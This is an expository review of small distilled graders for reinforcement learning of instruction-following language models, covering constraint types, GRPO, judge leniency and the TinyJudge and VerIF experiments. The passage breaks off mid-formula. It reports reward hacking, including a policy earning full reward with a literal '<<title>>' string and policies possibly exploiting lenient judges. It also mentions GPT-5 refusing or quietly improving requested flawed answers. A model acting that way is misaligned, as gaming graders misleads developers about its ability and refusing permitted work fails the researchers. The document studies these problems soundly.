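# Small distilled reward models as graders in language-model training

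## Background: constraints, graders and reward

Developers teach language models to follow instructions partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A grader is any model or program that supplies scores during training. A small distilled grader is a language model of roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to reproduce the verdicts of a much larger model using a fraction of the compute.

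Take an instruction of the kind that a policy has to learn to follow:

> Explain to a new colleague what it means to refactor code. Use no more than 150 words, return the answer as a JSON object with the keys "title" and "body", keep a professional tone, and build the explanation on the metaphor of pruning a bonsai.

This is one task with four constraints. The word limit is easy to check. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-line Python function for limits like this, which splits the answer at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with the limit. JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, is nearly as easy to check, because a standard parser either accepts the text or rejects it, and looking up two keys takes another line or so.

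A script can't check tone by counting features of the text, because an answer with no slang or exclamation marks can still be condescending. A script can't reliably check the metaphor either, though this seems more feasible. It can search for the word "bonsai", but the sentence "Refactoring has nothing to do with bonsai" would pass. Checking whether the answer explains refactoring through pruning requires understanding what the answer means.

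### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a requirement that a program can check, and a soft constraint is one that needs judgement of meaning. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives JSON output as an example of the first and a professional tone as an example of the second. A verdict is a grader's decision on a single constraint, and it can be either a yes or no or a probability that the answer complies.

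"Hard" refers to how a constraint is checked, so a response can satisfy a hard constraint without doing what the user intended. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction that asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A pattern-matching script accepts any text between paired brackets, so a policy can get the full reward by returning the literal string "<<title>>". This is a small example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure.

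Much of the evidence on small graders comes from policies trained on one data set, VerInstruct, which Peng and colleagues built and Zeng and colleagues reused. Peng and colleagues sampled 25,000 existing instructions with their answers from four public collections, then prompted Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to write constraints that each answer already satisfied. This keeps most of the constraints achievable, since at least one text meets them. Scripts added length limits based on the answer's actual length. Another model wrote a short checking program for each hard constraint, while soft constraints carry only a tag that routes them to a language model during training. After the team dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, 22,000 remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. All of the instructions are in English, and none involves a longer conversation.

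Peng and colleagues classify 77.7% of the constraints in VerInstruct as soft, including format constraints. Their main text lists format as hard, along with length and keywords, but their appendix classifies it as soft because a script cannot easily verify some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure. Counting the checkable formats as hard would lower the share, but they do not report by how much.

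Zeng and colleagues sorted the soft constraints of VerInstruct into seven families.

| Family | What it governs | Short example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Tone, atmosphere, persona | Answer as a weary film noir detective | 15,343 |
| Structure | Logical flow, or imitation of a loose form | Let the last paragraph respond to a hypothesis from the first | 16,456 |
| Semantic | Content to include or avoid, rhetorical devices | Use a bonsai metaphor and name no programming language | 34,782 |
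| Linguistic | Grammar, parts of speech, word forms | No passive voice, no sentence above 15 words | 36,162 |
| Language | Choice of language and switching between languages | Reply in Chinese with English technical terms | 17,185 |
| Layout | Paragraphs and lists on the page | Three paragraphs of equal length | 24,868 |
| Spatial | Position or visual weight of particular information | Put a given sentence at the very end | 17,340 |

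Several of these families are labelled soft, but code can check much of what they cover. A script can measure sentence length, compare paragraphs and look for a closing sentence. The linguistic family also includes a VerInstruct category that covers forbidden words, which a text search can find. Zeng and colleagues use JSON to illustrate hard constraints, yet the soft spatial family includes VerInstruct's "special format" category, whose prompt mentions JSON. Style, structure and semantic constraints depend most clearly on judgement.

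The counts are best read as relative sizes, because they add up to about 162,000, while 22,000 instructions with 6.2 constraints each on average would have only about 136,000, including the hard ones. Peng and colleagues mention merging constraints before counting them per instruction, which may explain the difference.

The division into seven categories isn't standard either. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge instruction-following, also uses seven categories, but they are numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action. Two of the names are the same in both studies, but the requirements are grouped differently, so a result for "style" in one study may not cover the same requirements as a result for "style" in the other.

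### Reinforcement learning with a grader in the loop

In each training step, the policy produces several answers to an instruction. A grader judges each answer against each constraint, and a rule combines the verdicts on an answer into a single number, its reward. The simplest rule is to use the share of constraints that the answer satisfies. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like those with higher rewards more probable.

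In most of the work on small graders that algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from a merely average one. GRPO drops that network and takes the average of the group as the expectation. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

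$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. Two brakes hold it back: a cap on how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the policy.

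Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bonsai instruction that satisfy four, three, three and two of the four constraints. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the best answer, discourages the worst, and does neither to the middle two.

If all four answers get the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the group provides no training signal. A grader that gives nearly every answer the same top score, a condition called saturation, therefore contributes little to training, no matter how often its scores are correct.

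The other consequence is that the division can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. Suppose the grader returns probabilities, and the four answers score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The last answer then gets an advantage of about −1.73, a heavier penalty than the one for failing two constraints out of four, even though the 0.01 difference may be only noise in the grader. Zeng and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator for numerical stability, but it changes the result little. GRPO depends on the grader to order the answers within each group correctly, and when the answers are close in quality, it still trains on whatever ordering the grader gives.

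Training requires a lot of grading. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*, Peng and colleagues sampled 16, and Zeng and colleagues sampled 8. Peng and colleagues used batches of 32 instructions, so they had 512 answers to score at every step. At 6.2 constraints per instruction, that would take about 3,200 calls if each constraint were graded separately. Researchers usually grade soft constraints with a large judge, meaning a general language model that they prompt to grade answers. Most large judges have 32 billion parameters or more. They are slow at this volume and make systematic errors.

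### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. To distill a grader, researchers collect instructions and answers, use the teacher to judge whether each answer meets its instruction's constraints, and train the small model to predict those verdicts. This avoids labeling the training examples by hand.

Studies use different teachers. Zeng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to teach models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter grader from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

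A teacher model can pass on how strongly it prefers one answer to another, which a label naming only the preferred answer would lose. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) recorded the larger model's preferences as proportions, for example 60% against 40%, and trained the small model to match them.

The small model also inherits the teacher's errors, so a grader that agrees with its teacher almost perfectly can still be wrong wherever the teacher is wrong. Zeng and colleagues list inherited errors among the limitations of their system, and Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4o's labels as a reference target rather than human ground truth.

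### Measuring a grader

Researchers measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which come from people in some studies and from a strong model in others. If "satisfied" is the positive verdict, precision is the share of constraints marked satisfied that really are satisfied, and recall is the share of satisfied constraints that the grader marks as satisfied. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints, so that the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The Matthews correlation measures how well verdicts agree with labels on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation. The Kendall correlation compares two rankings of the same answers pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings and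 −1 if every pair is reversed.

The choice among these measures matters because most constraints in a typical collection are satisfied (74.6% in Wen and colleagues' benchmark). On that benchmark, a grader that marked every constraint satisfied would have an accuracy and precision of 0.746, a recall of 1 and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.85. However, its F1 on violations would be zero, which lowers macro-F1 to 0.43, and it would not rank the answers. Wen and colleagues therefore report F1 separately for satisfied and violated constraints, use the Kendall correlation for ranking, and use the Matthews correlation to compare categories of constraint with different proportions of violations. Xie and colleagues use macro-F1 as their main measure on science questions for a similar reason.

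Zeng and colleagues report precision. A good argument for this choice is that each false "satisfied" rewards the policy for a violation. But precision doesn't measure how many good answers a grader rejects, so a grader that accepted only the most obvious cases could score very well.

### The benchmarks for trained policies

Separate tests measure the policy after training. Five recur in this field: IFEval, IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), Multi-IF, FollowBench and CFBench. Zeng and colleagues list the sizes and scoring methods given below.

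| Benchmark | Size | What it tests | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | About 500 | 25 types of hard constraint, such as word counts | Program |
| IFBench (Pyatkin) | 300 | 58 new types of hard constraint, to test generalisation | Program |
| Multi-IF | 4,501 | Hard constraints over three turns of conversation, in eight languages | Program |
| FollowBench | 820 | Hard and soft constraints, added one at a time to raise the difficulty | Program and language model |
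| CFBench | 1,000 | Hard and soft constraints in realistic requests | Language model |

Three of the five benchmarks contain no soft constraints. Only FollowBench and CFBench can show whether a policy has improved at tone or metaphor, and both use a language model for some or all of the scoring. Evidence of progress on soft constraints therefore depends partly on the same kind of judge whose reliability is in question.

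Two different tests published in 2025 are called IFBench. Pyatkin's evaluates policies and the one by Peng and colleagues evaluates graders, so their scores are not comparable. Peng's test has 444 instructions, each with two answers, and the grader has to pick the answer that follows the instruction better. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Peng and colleagues use their own IFBench in the *VERIF* paper, whereas Zeng and colleagues use Pyatkin's.

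### History

Researchers have trained one model on another's judgements and then used the trained model as the reward since at least 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. They trained a preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score, on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness. In 2023, Lee and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the labeller and the extra-small version as the reward model, which they described as a form of distillation. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% when the labels came from people. Both teams scored whole answers, not separate constraints. Researchers then turned to rewards from checkable rules. Lambert and colleagues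 applied them to instruction-following in *Tülu 3* (2024), for hard constraints only, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed format in mathematics, coding and logic. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training. Graders for single constraints developed over the same years. In *From Instructions to Constraints*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2024) paired constraints with verifiers, either scripts or model-based scorers, and ranked answers by how well they complied. In 2025, Peng and colleagues combined scripts for hard constraints with QwQ-32B for soft ones. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues gave three of the soft constraint families a small grader each, and Xie and colleagues used small models to grade the items of a question's marking scheme one at a time.

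## What goes wrong when a large model is the grader

Before building small graders, Zeng and colleagues tried the usual arrangement, in which scripts check hard constraints and a large model judges soft ones. They split VerInstruct into a small hard-only part and a much larger soft-only part, then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on each part and on the full mixture. The mixed runs each used one of four judges: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B or QwQ-32B. The soft-only run used Qwen3-32B. Using Qwen3-32B to judge the mixed data more than tripled training time.

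Soft-only training came out worst. On IFEval, the hard-only policy scored 80.8, the soft-only policy 77.8 and the mixed policy, with the same judge, 78.4. This was to be expected, because IFEval contains only hard constraints. But the soft-only policy also scored lower than the hard-only policy on a benchmark with many soft requirements. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to check each answer against a list of requirements. The soft-only policy met every requirement for 47% of instructions and the hard-only policy for 49%, although hard-only training had never rewarded tone or content.

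Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other starting models, with Qwen3-32B as the judge throughout.

| Starting model | Measure | Before | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Five-test average | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| | CFBench | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Five-test average | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| | CFBench | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
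| Qwen3-8B | Five-test average | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| | CFBench | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Five-test average | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| | CFBench | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |

Zeng and colleagues write in *TinyJudge* that hard-only training consistently beat both alternatives, including on CFBench, but their table doesn't support this for mixed data. On CFBench, mixed training beat hard-only for two of the starting models and tied for the other two. On the five-test average, each did better for two models. An earlier paper by the same team, *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has the same table and more accurately describes hard-only training as "on par" with mixed.

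The evidence against soft-only training is stronger, but the averages exaggerate it. Soft-only training had the lowest average of the three settings for every starting model, and on IFBench it left both Qwen2.5 models slightly worse than before training. However, the three tests without soft constraints tilt the average towards hard-only training. On CFBench and FollowBench alone, hard-only leads soft-only by 0.8 to 1.5 points for the Qwen models and trails by 0.2 for Llama. These gaps are small, given that a score near 50% on CFBench's 1,000 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the table has a single score for each setting. Still, in these runs, training only on soft constraints graded by Qwen3-32B gave no visible advantage, even on the tests that include soft constraints.

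### Leniency

The judge is an obvious possible source of the problem. To measure its errors, Zeng and colleagues had three researchers label answers from the untrained policy, 100 for hard constraints and 100 for soft ones. They marked hard constraints pass or fail and soft ones on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. A fourth person settled serious disagreements. Agreement was good for hard constraints (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and lower for soft ones (0.72).

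Both papers report the same precision figures. Zeng and colleagues add, in the earlier one, the share of non-compliant answers that each grader caught.

| Grader | Method | Hard: precision | Hard: violations caught | Soft: precision | Soft: violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Program | 96.0 | 81.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Batch | 86.0 | 65.7 | 86.3 | 63.8 |
| | One at a time | 85.8 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 74.5 |
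| Qwen3-32B | Batch | 76.5 | 30.6 | 74.5 | 20.9 |
| | One at a time | 82.6 | 59.3 | 83.5 | 54.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Batch | 80.7 | 44.1 | 78.2 | 33.1 |
| | One at a time | 83.8 | 61.7 | 83.9 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Batch | 71.5 | 9.2 | 71.8 | 12.3 |
| | One at a time | 74.5 | 29.6 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

The violation columns matter more than the precision columns, because precision largely hides leniency, the tendency to overlook violations. In batch judgement, where one call covers all of an instruction's constraints, Qwen3-32B caught only about a fifth of the answers that broke a soft constraint. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers violate something. A judge that passes all 70 good answers and catches 6 of the 30 bad ones has a precision of 70/94, or 74.5%, and catches 20% of violations. Those figures almost exactly match Qwen3-32B's results. A judge that passed all 100 answers would have a precision of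 70%, so a precision in the mid-70s is only slightly better than what a judge would get without grading.

Judging one requirement at a time helps a great deal. In the same example, Qwen3-32B would then catch about 16 of the 30 bad answers. All four judges caught more violations this way, and precision rose in every case except Gemini on hard constraints, where it was flat. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding a second soft constraint lowered precision by 2.5 points and the share of violations caught by 5.6 points. They suspect that assessing several requirements together introduces some bias, but they don't identify it.

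The exact figures should be treated as approximate. If each answer counts once, a precision near 80% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about four points. *TinyJudge* gives CFBench as the source of the hard examples, while *Precision over Diversity* gives IFEval, and the two papers report slightly different agreement scores for what seems to be the same labelling exercise. The rule checker also missed nearly a fifth of the violations that people found. Still, the gap between 20.9% and 54.7% of violations caught is too large for sampling error to explain easily.

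A related problem is that more recent judges can be little or no more accurate than one that always gives the same answer. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 653 constraints (met, partly met or not met) and asked seven models to grade them in batches. People had marked 555 as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right 80.9% of the time.

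A score below 85% can't come from leniency alone. The judge must have wrongly faulted more satisfied constraints than the number of violated or partly met ones it labelled correctly, so newer judges make errors in both directions. But Lee and colleagues found that the representative judges they examined were best at recognising satisfied constraints, worse on violated ones and worst on partly met ones, which they passed more often than they labelled correctly. For the bonsai instruction, such a judge would accept an answer that mentions pruning once and then drops the metaphor.

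### Reward hacking or a noisy grader

The training curves are also evidence against large judges. The soft-only policy earned rewards about 4% higher than the hard-only policy in training, but scored about 2% lower on tests. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. They think the judge misses many violations, the policy finds the kinds of answer the judge wrongly accepts, and training reinforces those answers.

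This is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. A script scored one policy on hard constraints and a model scored the other on soft constraints, so the two rewards can't be compared directly. A lenient judge gives high rewards from the first step, before the policy can learn to exploit it. Hard constraints may also be more difficult to satisfy, which is how Peng and colleagues explain the low rewards in their code-only run. They too saw higher and faster-growing rewards under a language-model grader, and they mention hacking as a possible cause. But their policy with the higher reward also did better on the tests, so a high reward from a large judge isn't enough to diagnose hacking.

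Noise may account for much of the damage. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on hard constraints while randomly replacing some rewards with a full score. Because these errors were random, a policy couldn't learn to exploit them. Replacing up to 10% of rewards did no harm, probably because most groups of answers kept their ranking, but performance fell as the noise grew. They then estimated how much of this noise would match the judge's missed violations. At matched levels, the hard-only, soft-only and mixed policies scored almost the same on IFEval, within half a point when the noise was 50%. This is good evidence that an unreliable reward hurts training, and it means the IFEval gap can be explained without hacking. It doesn't settle the question for soft constraints, because their account of the CFBench results contradicts itself. They report that the hard-only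 policy was well ahead on CFBench, then conclude that noisy hard-only training fails to generalise.

The training data are a third possible cause. Some instructions never yield a reward, perhaps because their constraints are practically impossible to satisfy together. Zeng and colleagues ran a short trial, removed every instruction on which the policy had never succeeded, and trained again. The 7B model's five-test average rose to 62.7, compared with 57.3 for ordinary mixed training. Also limiting each instruction to one soft constraint, which makes the judge's task easier, raised it to 64.8. Removing the failed instructions, which doesn't affect the judge, helped more than simplifying the judge's task, and its effect was far larger than any difference between hard-only and mixed data.

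It is also hard to connect the choice of judge to the results. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge produces a better policy. But in the mixed runs, the policy trained with Qwen2.5-32B, the most lenient judge in the human-labelled test, had the best IFEval score of the four (79.0), and the policy trained with QwQ-32B had the worst (76.8). On CFBench, the four policies ranged only from 48 to 51, and the one trained with Qwen3-32B scored highest.

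Human labels on answers from successive stages of a soft-only run would test the hacking claim directly. If the judge's pass rate kept rising while the human pass rate stalled or fell, the policy would be hacking the judge. Zeng and colleagues labelled only answers from the untrained model, so their figures apply to the judge before the policy had adapted to it.

### VerIF

Peng and colleagues reached a more favourable view of large judges from the same data set. In their system, VerIF, a set of generated Python scripts checks an answer's hard constraints and returns 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, reads all the soft constraints in one call and also returns 1 only if the answer meets every one. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer to the bonsai instruction that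 gets the length, JSON and tone right but omits the metaphor earns 0.5, the same as one that also gets the tone wrong.

They chose this division after a trial on their own IFBench. Scripts alone picked the better answer in 48.6% of cases, QwQ-32B alone in 37.4%, and the two together in 58.1%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, still splits the work this way. It uses programs for the conditions they can check and a large judge for the rest, such as a preference that the user mentioned several turns earlier. It gives a positive reward only if the answer meets every condition.

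Peng and colleagues tested what each part of the grader contributed by removing parts of it when training Tülu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

| Grading during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Full VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B grades all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
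| QwQ-32B grades soft constraints, hard ones ungraded | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Scripts grade hard constraints, soft ones ungraded | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Full VerIF, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Removing the language-model grader lowered the CFBench score from 72.0 to 59.0, below the starting model's 63.0. The IFEval score also fell by almost ten points, even though IFEval has no soft constraints. Peng and colleagues conclude that every part of the grader is needed. This is nearly right, but the policy trained without grading hard constraints scored a point higher on CFBench than the one trained with full VerIF.

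*Instructions are all you need*, from a third group (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), also supports the use of scripts. They trained a policy with scripts for hard constraints and a learned reward model for soft ones. When they gave the reward model all the constraints, the policy's IFEval score fell by 4.2 points and its CFBench score by 2.0. Peng and colleagues saw drops of 2.8 and 2.0 points from the equivalent change.

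### Two results from one data set

The disagreement is about the value of the soft constraints. The table shows the corresponding runs side by side, with Qwen figures from Zeng and colleagues and Tülu figures from Peng and colleagues.

| Constraints graded | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CFBench | Tülu 3 SFT: IFEval | Tülu 3 SFT: CFBench (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 44 | 68.4 | 63 |
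| Hard only | 80.8 | 49 | 74.7 | 59 |
| Soft only | 77.8 | 47 | 76.2 | 73 |
| Both | 78.4 | 51 | 84.5 | 72 |

The CFBench columns aren't on the same scale. The Tülu figures come from the June 2025 preprint. In the conference version that November, Peng and colleagues lowered their main CFBench scores from 63.0 to 32.0 for Tülu 3 SFT and from 72.0 to 42.0 after training with VerIF. The new figures look more reliable, since Ren and colleagues measured the VerIF model at 41.0. The gain from full training hardly changed, but the 13-point drop isn't directly comparable with the two-point differences in the Qwen column.

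Rescaling can't explain all of the disagreement, because the IFEval results also conflict. Hard-only grading beat soft-only grading by 3 points for Qwen but trailed it by 1.5 points for Tülu. At least five differences between the experiments could be responsible.

The most important difference may be what "hard only" meant. Zeng and colleagues sorted the training data, so their hard-only policy trained only on hard constraints. Peng and colleagues describe removing a grader, not constraints. If the instructions stayed the same, their policy still received requests for a certain tone or content but earned no reward for complying. This could have taught it to neglect soft constraints, which would explain why its CFBench score fell below the starting point. Neither team tested this explanation.

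The starting models also differ. Tülu 3 SFT had been trained only on example answers, so it probably had more to gain from feedback on soft constraints than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished instruction-following model. Results for the Llama model in Zeng and colleagues' repeat runs support this idea a little, because mixed data beat hard-only data by three points on CFBench and 1.3 points on IFEval.

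The choice of judge can't fully explain why the two papers' results differ. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used Qwen3-32B, which caught fewer violations. But when Zeng and colleagues used QwQ-32B to judge the soft constraints in mixed training, the policy scored 76.8 on IFEval and 48 on CFBench, no better than with hard-only training. The papers may also have used different judge prompts, and neither shows that the prompts were the same.

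VerIF gives half marks for satisfying one of the two groups of constraints, whereas *Precision over Diversity* describes an all-or-nothing reward. Under that rule, an answer that meets every hard constraint earns nothing if the judge wrongly rejects its tone.

Finally, the runs differ in length. Peng and colleagues kept the version of the policy that scored best on IFEval, usually from within the first 200 steps, with 32 instructions per step. Zeng and colleagues list a batch size of 128 and either 400 or 600 steps, depending on the paper, although the reward curves for these runs stop at around step 125. The policies Zeng and colleagues trained probably saw far more graded answers, which would give them more opportunity to exploit a judge or learn its errors. Peng and colleagues may also have limited these effects in their VerIF policies by choosing versions by IFEval score.

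The two papers differ in too many ways to establish whether hard or soft constraints are better for training when used alone. They conflict less about using both. On CFBench, training on both beat training on hard constraints alone in each experiment, by two points for Qwen and by 13 on the preprint's scale for Tülu. Neither result is a reason to drop soft constraints from training. Both are consistent with a large judge adding something useful to scripts, but less than it could because it misses too many violations.

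## Training a small grader on a larger model's verdicts

With distillation, the large model runs before the policy's training begins, and only the small grader runs during it. The procedure has five steps: collecting constraints, sampling answers, labeling them with the large model, splitting the data and fitting the small model.

Three groups carried out these steps quite differently. Zeng and colleagues built TinyJudge, a set of three 0.6-billion-parameter graders for style, structure and semantic constraints. Peng and colleagues built IF-Verifier-7B to replace QwQ-32B in VerIF with a model that takes less compute to run. Xie and colleagues left a small model unchanged and trained only a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

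| | TinyJudge | IF-Verifier-7B | Rubric probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Qwen3-0.6B, one per family | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-1.7B, frozen |
| Teacher | Gemini 3.0 Pro | QwQ-32B | GPT-4o |
| Training target | Yes or no | Step-by-step critique | Yes or no |
| Amount of data | Not stated | About 130,000 critiques | 3,766 labels for the policy run, 18,032 for the main accuracy test |
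| Output | Yes or no | Critique with a verdict | Probability |

### Collecting constraints and answers

Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro add a soft constraint to each VerInstruct instruction. This let them choose the constraint family, so the style grader's data contain only style constraints.

To add variety, Peng and colleagues generated another 20,000 instructions in the same way as VerInstruct, then added complex requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Infinity Instruct, a large public set of training instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct extracted the constraints from each request and sorted them into those that a simple lexical rule can check, those that require understanding meaning, and fragments with no content.

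Xie and colleagues sampled 1,500 questions from RaR-Science, a collection in which each science question already comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. These rubrics have 6 to 11 criteria, 7.5 on average. Some criteria describe mistakes, and the team reworded these to ask whether the answer avoids the mistake, so that a "yes" always counts in the answer's favour.

A second data set, PointRubric, was built from 3,000 general questions. GPT-4o condensed each question's rubric into two hard criteria and four soft ones, with each hard criterion counting three times as much as a soft one. "Hard" here means mandatory rather than checkable by a program. A manual check of 50 condensed rubrics found that three had dropped an important requirement. One of these, for a browser game, no longer included the game's core mechanics.

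The next step is to sample answers, and some of them have to be failures, because a grader can't learn to recognise violations without examples of them. An easy way to get both good and bad answers is to use several models of different strength. Zeng and colleagues used the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and the weaker Llama3.2-3B. They later trained the two Qwen models as policies, so the graders' training data included answers like the first ones they would have to score. Peng and colleagues drew answers from six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of which reason before answering. Xie and colleagues' science data is less varied, with only the original reference answer and one answer from Qwen3-4B for each question.

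For PointRubric, Xie and colleagues had models write four answers of differing quality to each question. One was meant to satisfy the whole rubric, one to fail it, and one to follow about half of it, while the fourth was written without access to the rubric. GPT-5 often refused to write bad answers or wrote better ones than requested, so GPT-4o wrote most of them. GPT-4o then graded all four, and they kept a question only if the good answer got full marks, the bad one got at most 3 out of 10, and at least one answer scored in between. This left 1,042 of the 2,902 questions. The filter removed many cases in which GPT-4o's grade didn't match the intended quality, so PointRubric's answers are probably easier to grade than a policy's ordinary output.

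### The teacher's verdicts and their price

Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro to label each combination of instruction, soft constraint and answer yes or no. QwQ-32B instead wrote a step-by-step critique of whether each answer satisfied the instruction. Each critique covers the whole instruction, which suits VerIF because its grader judges all the soft constraints in a single call.

GPT-4o received a complete rubric and returned one line per criterion, with a short justification and a verdict. The small graders that Xie and colleagues tested receive one criterion at a time. Batching the criteria for GPT-4o saves money because it processes each answer once instead of seven or eight times. But in Zeng and colleagues' human-labelled test, judges caught fewer violations when they graded criteria in batches. GPT-4o wasn't one of those judges, and people largely agreed with its labels on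 PointRubric, so it's unclear how much batching affected the reference labels.

The labels are cheap. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for 3,766 labels on 500 answers and about $11.62 for 18,032 labels on 2,400 answers. Both come to roughly 1,550 labels per dollar and half a cent per answer.

A team that uses a commercial model as the grader pays for grading again in every run. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, includes a small demonstration in which Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer during training. Grading 12,800 answers (50 steps, with 32 instructions per step and 8 answers to each) cost about $12, or about a tenth of a cent per answer. GPT-4o's price was much higher, at about half a cent per answer. Xie and colleagues' policy run was longer, with about 25,600 answers up to the version they evaluated. Grading them all with GPT-4o would have cost about $124,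 some fifty times the price of the labels for the probe.

These sums are small for a company and modest even for a university group, so price alone is a weak argument for distillation at this scale. A more practical reason, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that rate limits make commercial models unworkable as graders during training. Xie and colleagues add that results that depend on a commercial model are hard to reproduce once the provider changes or withdraws the model.

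### Splitting the data by question

Xie and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set, because such answers share facts, vocabulary and criteria. If a question had answers in both the training and test sets, a grader could score well by memorizing which criteria that question's answers tend to fail. They used 1,000 science questions for training, 200 for development (choosing settings such as the cut-off between yes and no) and 300 for the final test. For PointRubric, the numbers were 417, 104 and 521.

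Zeng and colleagues held out 5% of their data for validation but do not say whether they split it by question. Peng and colleagues evaluated IF-Verifier-7B through the policies trained with it, not by its agreement with QwQ-32B on unseen answers.

### Three ways to read out a verdict

The obvious way to get a verdict from a language model is to have it write one. TinyJudge does this, with the small models' reasoning mode switched off. To train the grader for family *k*, Zeng and colleagues minimise

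$$L(\theta_k) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,y,r)\sim D_k} \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, I, y;\, \theta_k)$$

Here *I* is the instruction with its constraint, *y* is the answer, *r* is the teacher's verdict written as text, and *D*ₖ is the labelled data for that family. The sum runs over the tokens of the verdict. This is the standard loss for fine-tuning a language model, with the verdict as the text to predict.

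IF-Verifier-7B also writes a critique. The loss has the same form, with QwQ-32B's critique in place of *r*, so most of the tokens the model learns to predict belong to the reasoning and very few to the verdict. Peng and colleagues trained it for two passes over the data. Writing a critique lets the model work through several constraints before giving a verdict, but it takes time. IF-Verifier-7B needed about 120 seconds to grade a batch of 512 answers on one H800 GPU, while QwQ-32B needed about 180 seconds on eight H800s.

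A written yes or no has two drawbacks. It hides how close the decision was, and sometimes the model writes something that a script can't parse. The second method avoids both by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to two possible next words. For a question *q*, an answer *y* and a criterion *c*, Xie and colleagues compute the log-probability margin

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid q, y, c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid q, y, c)$$

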